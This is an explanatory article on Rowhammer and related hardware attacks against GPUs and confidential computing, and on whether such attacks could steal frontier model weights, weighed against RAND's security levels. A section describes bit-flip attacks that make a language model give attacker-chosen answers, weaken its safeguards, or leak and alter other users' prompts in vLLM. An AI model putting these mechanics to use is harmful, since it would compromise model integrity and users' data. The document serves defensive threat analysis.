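The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times as many flips compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000, a much less vulnerable card. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. Even the smaller increase makes it far more likely that two or three flips will fall in the same block of data, which an attacker needs to get past ECC.

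On these GPUs, ECC protects each 16-byte block separately. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 double-flip errors, which ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip, which it failed to recognise.

A double flip normally makes the driver stop every program on the GPU, which stays unusable until someone resets it. An attacker could crash the card this way about once an hour. But the driver takes around 10 milliseconds to react, and in the meantime programs can still use the corrupted data. If the double flip hits a page table, an attacker has enough time to gain root access, which took less than a millisecond. The double-flip attack works only with the IOMMU off, because GPUBreach's method of bypassing the IOMMU takes too long.

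The triple flip is more dangerous. ECC treats it as a single flip and "corrects" a fourth bit that was fine, so nothing crashes and the attacker can take as long as they need. Lin and colleagues used it to gain root rights with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and using them to take over the GPU's memory took less than two minutes.

Lin and colleagues show GPUThor defeating error correction (ECC) only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that it did so on four types of card. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn on ECC. GPUThor caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with other kinds of memory, including HBM.

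NVIDIA published new advice on 21 August 2026, and OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed it on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and suggests data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone will not solve the problem, and NVIDIA also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets and to review who shares their GPUs.

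According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. That is consistent with the double flips, but GPUThor's triple flip got past the IOMMU. Monitoring can also miss an attack, because the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip does not trigger the automatic replacement of faulty rows that might otherwise alert an administrator. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row opens.

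### Language models

Studies of bit flips in language models often simulate the flips in software, where a researcher can change any bit. An attacker using real memory can flip only the weak cells, and only in the direction each cell allows. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) reviews which studies used real flips. Yamamoto and Matsuura's study was entirely simulated. CacheTrap identified which stored values an attacker should change and reproduced GPUHammer's flips in a separate experiment.

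The attack in *TFL* (2026) used Rowhammer on real main memory to make a language model give the attacker's chosen answers to selected prompts, with at most 50 flips in the model's last layer. The memory modules had about 5.5 million bits that could flip, so the attacker had many to choose from. Researchers have also used real flips in GPU memory to weaken a language model's safeguards.

Wang and colleagues applied the idea behind the page-table attacks to the software that serves language models. To avoid repeating work, this software keeps the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. vLLM, a widely used serving program, divides these results into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which user's request. A flipped bit in the table can connect the attacker's request to another user's text, which the model may then reveal in its answer. It can also connect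 another user's request to text the attacker wrote.

The first kind of attack exposed users' text in all seven models that Wang and colleagues tested. They tested the second kind on 248 scenarios based on patients' messages to a medical service. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the originals while still seeming to fit the patient's question, depending on the model and on which of five other models judged the answers. As a proof of concept, Wang and colleagues carried out both kinds of attack on vLLM with real Rowhammer, but they only emulated the flips for two other serving programs. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a fix that checks the table's entries, with some loss of speed.

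## Could these attacks steal the weights of a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and their developers keep most of them secret. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how someone might steal one. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building.

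Side channels are one of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are too large and side channels too slow. It is more concerned about leaks of small secrets, such as the key that decrypts the weights. It lists fault attacks, such as firing a laser at a chip, separately under physical tampering.

RAND does not mention Rowhammer or DeepSteal, although DeepSteal had appeared two years earlier, so nothing in the document suggests that DeepSteal influenced it. RAND does cite work on GPU side channels by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, and warns that GPUs may leak information about weights through temperature, sound, power use and shared resources.

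The architecture, which DeepTheft recovered from power readings, gets less attention than the weights because RAND considers it harder to protect. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the study to this kind of know-how and notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of it, so a side channel looks like a laborious way to get the same information.

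### Security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each level should stop. The budgets in the table are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | Measures relevant to hardware attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs ($1,000) | Encrypted storage where practical |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists ($10,000) | Weights kept only on servers, with stronger encryption |
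| SL3 | Criminal groups ($1 million) and insiders | No sharing of machines with other organisations; limits on what staff can copy |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations ($10 million) | A separate room for the hardware; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations ($1 billion) | Complete network isolation or tamper-proof devices; added noise and delays to hide side channels |

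Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. By 2026 RAND thought most frontier developers might already be taking many of the lower-level measures, at least those for protecting know-how, because those measures are close to normal industry practice.

Developers have also set their own standards. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which took effect in May 2025, was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers. It explicitly did not cover states that specifically target the company, so its aim was closer to SL3 than to SL4.

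### The problem of scale

DeepSteal took 10.4 days to recover about 10 million most significant bits. At that rate, one machine would need about 2,800 years to get the most significant bits of a model with a trillion weights:

(10^12 ÷ 10^7) × 10.4 days ≈ 1.04 million days ≈ 2,800 years.

Even then the attacker would not have a working model. DeepSteal filled in the missing bits by training a substitute on about 8% of the victim's training data. For a frontier model this would be a huge undertaking. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. An attacker with the data and computers to do this would have less reason to steal a model.

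The attacker could instead try to read enough of each weight to skip the training. Models still work reasonably well when their weights are cut to four bits each, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four. At DeepSteal's full rate of about 70 bits a second, reading four bits from each of a trillion weights would take 1,800 years. If errors were as common as in DeepSteal's tests and independent of one another, about one weight in six would also be wrong.

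A popular model runs on many machines, so an attacker could read different bits from each. With 10,000 machines, the attack would take about 100 days instead of 2,800 years. But the attacker would need a program running next to the model on every machine, vulnerable memory in all of them, and a way to force the model out to disk thousands of times without anyone noticing. The developer might also replace the model before the attack finished.

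An attacker who breaks the isolation between programs doesn't have to leak anything bit by bit. GPUBreach used bit flips only to take control of a GPU's page tables, then read the memory directly. Lin and colleagues scanned about 47 GB in under five minutes. That is more than a billion bits a second, roughly 18 million times as fast as DeepSteal.

They made this scan while looking for encryption keys in cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption. The library left a private key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time. After narrowing the search to about 100 likely pages, they recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, which may be enough because an attacker can keep trying. A key is the sort of small secret that RAND worried about, although here the attacker read it from memory rather than getting it through a slow leak.

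### Getting the weights out

At four bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 GB. An attacker who copies them within the data centre must still send them somewhere else. An unrestricted connection of one gigabit a second could do this in a little over an hour, so several of RAND's measures limit outgoing data.

At SL3, researchers who need to run their own code on the weights may do so on a server that limits its output, for instance to 400 KB an hour. Sending 500 GB at that rate would take more than 140 years. The limit would cancel most of GPUBreach's speed advantage, but it would not affect DeepSteal, which is already slower than the limit.

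SL4 applies a limit to every connection and enforces it in hardware, for example with cables of limited data capacity. RAND suggests that the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. It also recommends a wide safety margin, because with some kinds of model a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from a quarter of the weights.

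Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A rough calculation shows why they might be disruptive. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 TB, so a limit of 5% a year would allow 100 GB, or about 3 KB a second. At about four bytes per token (a word fragment), the whole installation could send out only around 800 tokens a second. That might be enough for a small group of researchers but not for a data centre serving the public. A developer could divide the model's copies among many separate installations, each with its own allowance, but would then have more places to defend.

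At SL5, RAND also allows no more than 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network. If this were the only limit, a four-bit copy of the example model could leave in ten months. The protection comes mainly from the other rules, including SL4's percentage limit and a requirement that several people approve anything that leaves.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. It similarly reasoned that a model's size makes it slow to steal through a narrow connection, which gives the company time to notice.

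Limits on outgoing data work only if the developer controls the connections. In the usual laboratory scenario, the attacker is another customer on the same machine and could send out the copied weights as its own ordinary traffic. These limits therefore make most sense on machines the developer doesn't share.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

If developers don't share machines, attackers also can't rent space next to the victim, which is how most attacks in this field start. They first have to get a program onto the developer's own machine. This is possible, as RAND shows with the case of someone slipping a malicious component into an early-release version of PyTorch, the framework DeepSteal's victims used. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker either shares a GPU with the victim or runs an ordinary unprivileged program on a single-user machine. In the second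 case, the attacker needs another way in, but Rowhammer could then turn a minor break-in into full control of the machine.

The type of memory is another obstacle. The successful GPU attacks all targeted GDDR6 memory, but the data-centre chips that run large models mostly use HBM. Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on GPUs with HBM when they wrote about GPUBreach, and GPUThor later failed to flip any bits in HBM.

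However, Rowhammer can also affect HBM. In 2023 Olgun and colleagues caused bit flips in HBM2, an older version, by mounting the chips on test boards that gave them direct control over the memory. An attacker on a GPU has much less control and must also get past any protections the manufacturer has added. HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chips, which Lin and colleagues expect to reduce the threat but not remove it. They also note that NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer covers Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that include its recent data-centre GPUs. HBM seems to be a real barrier for now, but the evidence is only that attempts so far have failed, which doesn't prove that an attack is impossible.

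A frontier model is also too big for one GPU. Even at four bits per weight, the example model would fill 11 cards with 48 GB of memory each, and GPUBreach takes over one card at a time. An attacker who used it to gain root access on the host could probably reach the other GPUs in the same server. A model spread over several servers would require several break-ins, or some other way to move between them.

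GPUBreach also requires unified memory, a feature that lets the processor and GPU share one set of addresses. Some ways of dividing a GPU among virtual machines disable it. Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect as unknown on GPUs that use confidential computing or NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, which is common on server cards.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing encrypts a running program's memory and isolates the program even from the machine's operator. It also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code is running on which kind of chip. The developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine with a satisfactory attestation. RAND adds that the approved code should be able to output only the model's answers.

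RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 they considered the GPU versions too immature for production use. In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company that had contributed to RAND's study, published a design for confidential inference, which answers users' queries inside such a protected environment. The design aims to protect both the weights and the users' data.

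Encryption would defeat DeepSteal, but it is less clear whether confidential computing would stop attacks inside a GPU. NVIDIA's H100, its first GPU to support confidential computing, blocks outside access to its memory but does not encrypt it. If an attacker's program were already running inside the protected environment and could flip bits in the page tables, it could read the environment's data. But the H100 uses HBM, so the attacker would first need a kind of Rowhammer attack that nobody has demonstrated.

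Researchers have had more success against the processor's side of the system. The Symposium published three such attacks: BadRAM in 2025, and Battering RAM and TEE.fail in 2026. All three target the connection between the processor and its main memory.

BadRAM, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, makes a memory module misreport its size, so that two different addresses lead to the same cells. A dishonest operator can then reach protected data through the second address. The attack used about $10 of equipment and undermined attestation on AMD's servers. AMD responded with a firmware update that checks the memory when the machine starts. Battering RAM gets around such checks by placing a $50 circuit board between the processor and the memory. The board behaves normally at first and redirects addresses later. The attack worked on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory.

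TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended this kind of attack to DDR5 with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone who records the encrypted traffic can tell when a value repeats. They used these patterns to recover secret keys, including those that Intel processors use to sign attestations.

A stolen signing key is a serious problem for NVIDIA's system too. A GPU in confidential mode works with a protected virtual machine on the processor, and the developer has to trust the attestations of both. Chuang and colleagues showed that someone who can forge the processor's attestation can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one with a genuine NVIDIA GPU, without breaking the GPU. A developer fooled this way would send the decryption key to a machine whose operator could read everything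 on it.

These attacks generally require physical access to the server, although an administrator could carry out BadRAM with software alone on some poorly protected memory modules. A technician, a hardware supplier or a government with power over the data centre might be able to carry out these attacks, but another cloud customer could not. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, but protection from the machine's operator is a large part of what confidential computing is supposed to offer.

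RAND foresaw part of the problem when it asked for protection against physical attacks and noted that the GPU versions of the time lacked it. The regular searches for unauthorised devices that it recommends from SL3 up would also help, as would the frequent inspections at SL5 of isolated machines for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. Confidential computing therefore seems more useful as an addition to a guarded building than as a replacement for one.

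### Who would use a hardware attack?

Most attackers have easier options. RAND cites a subscription service that provides fake login pages for $400 a month, and Google's finding that weak passwords account for nearly half of security incidents on its cloud customers' accounts. Previously unknown software flaws sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, but their views on side channels differed widely.

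The known leaks of important models also support the sceptics. RAND counts at least one and arguably two, from Meta and Mistral. Meta's model leaked after the company had shared it with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. There is less evidence that attackers have used hardware flaws. Spectre and Meltdown, which let programs read memory they should not, affected a huge number of processors, but RAND says it is uncertain how much anyone has exploited them.

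The absence of known cases is weaker evidence about states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. States have also long used side channels. American officials knew during the Second World War that equipment leaked secrets through stray signals, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared only in 1985. After the war, the CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine.

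Cost is also less of a deterrent to a state. RAND points out that intelligence agencies reuse the tools they develop, so a single operation can cost far less than the research behind it. Seven people at one university developed GPUBreach, whereas RAND's top category of attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and several years. A team of that size might find a way to flip bits in HBM, and would have little reason to publish it.

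A state would probably combine methods. It might use a software flaw or a recruited employee to get a program onto the right machine, Rowhammer to gain control of it, and another method to get the data out. The hardware attack would then need only a few well-placed flips, so the 2,800-year estimate would not apply. The best defense would be to make the other steps difficult too, which is why RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were already enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.
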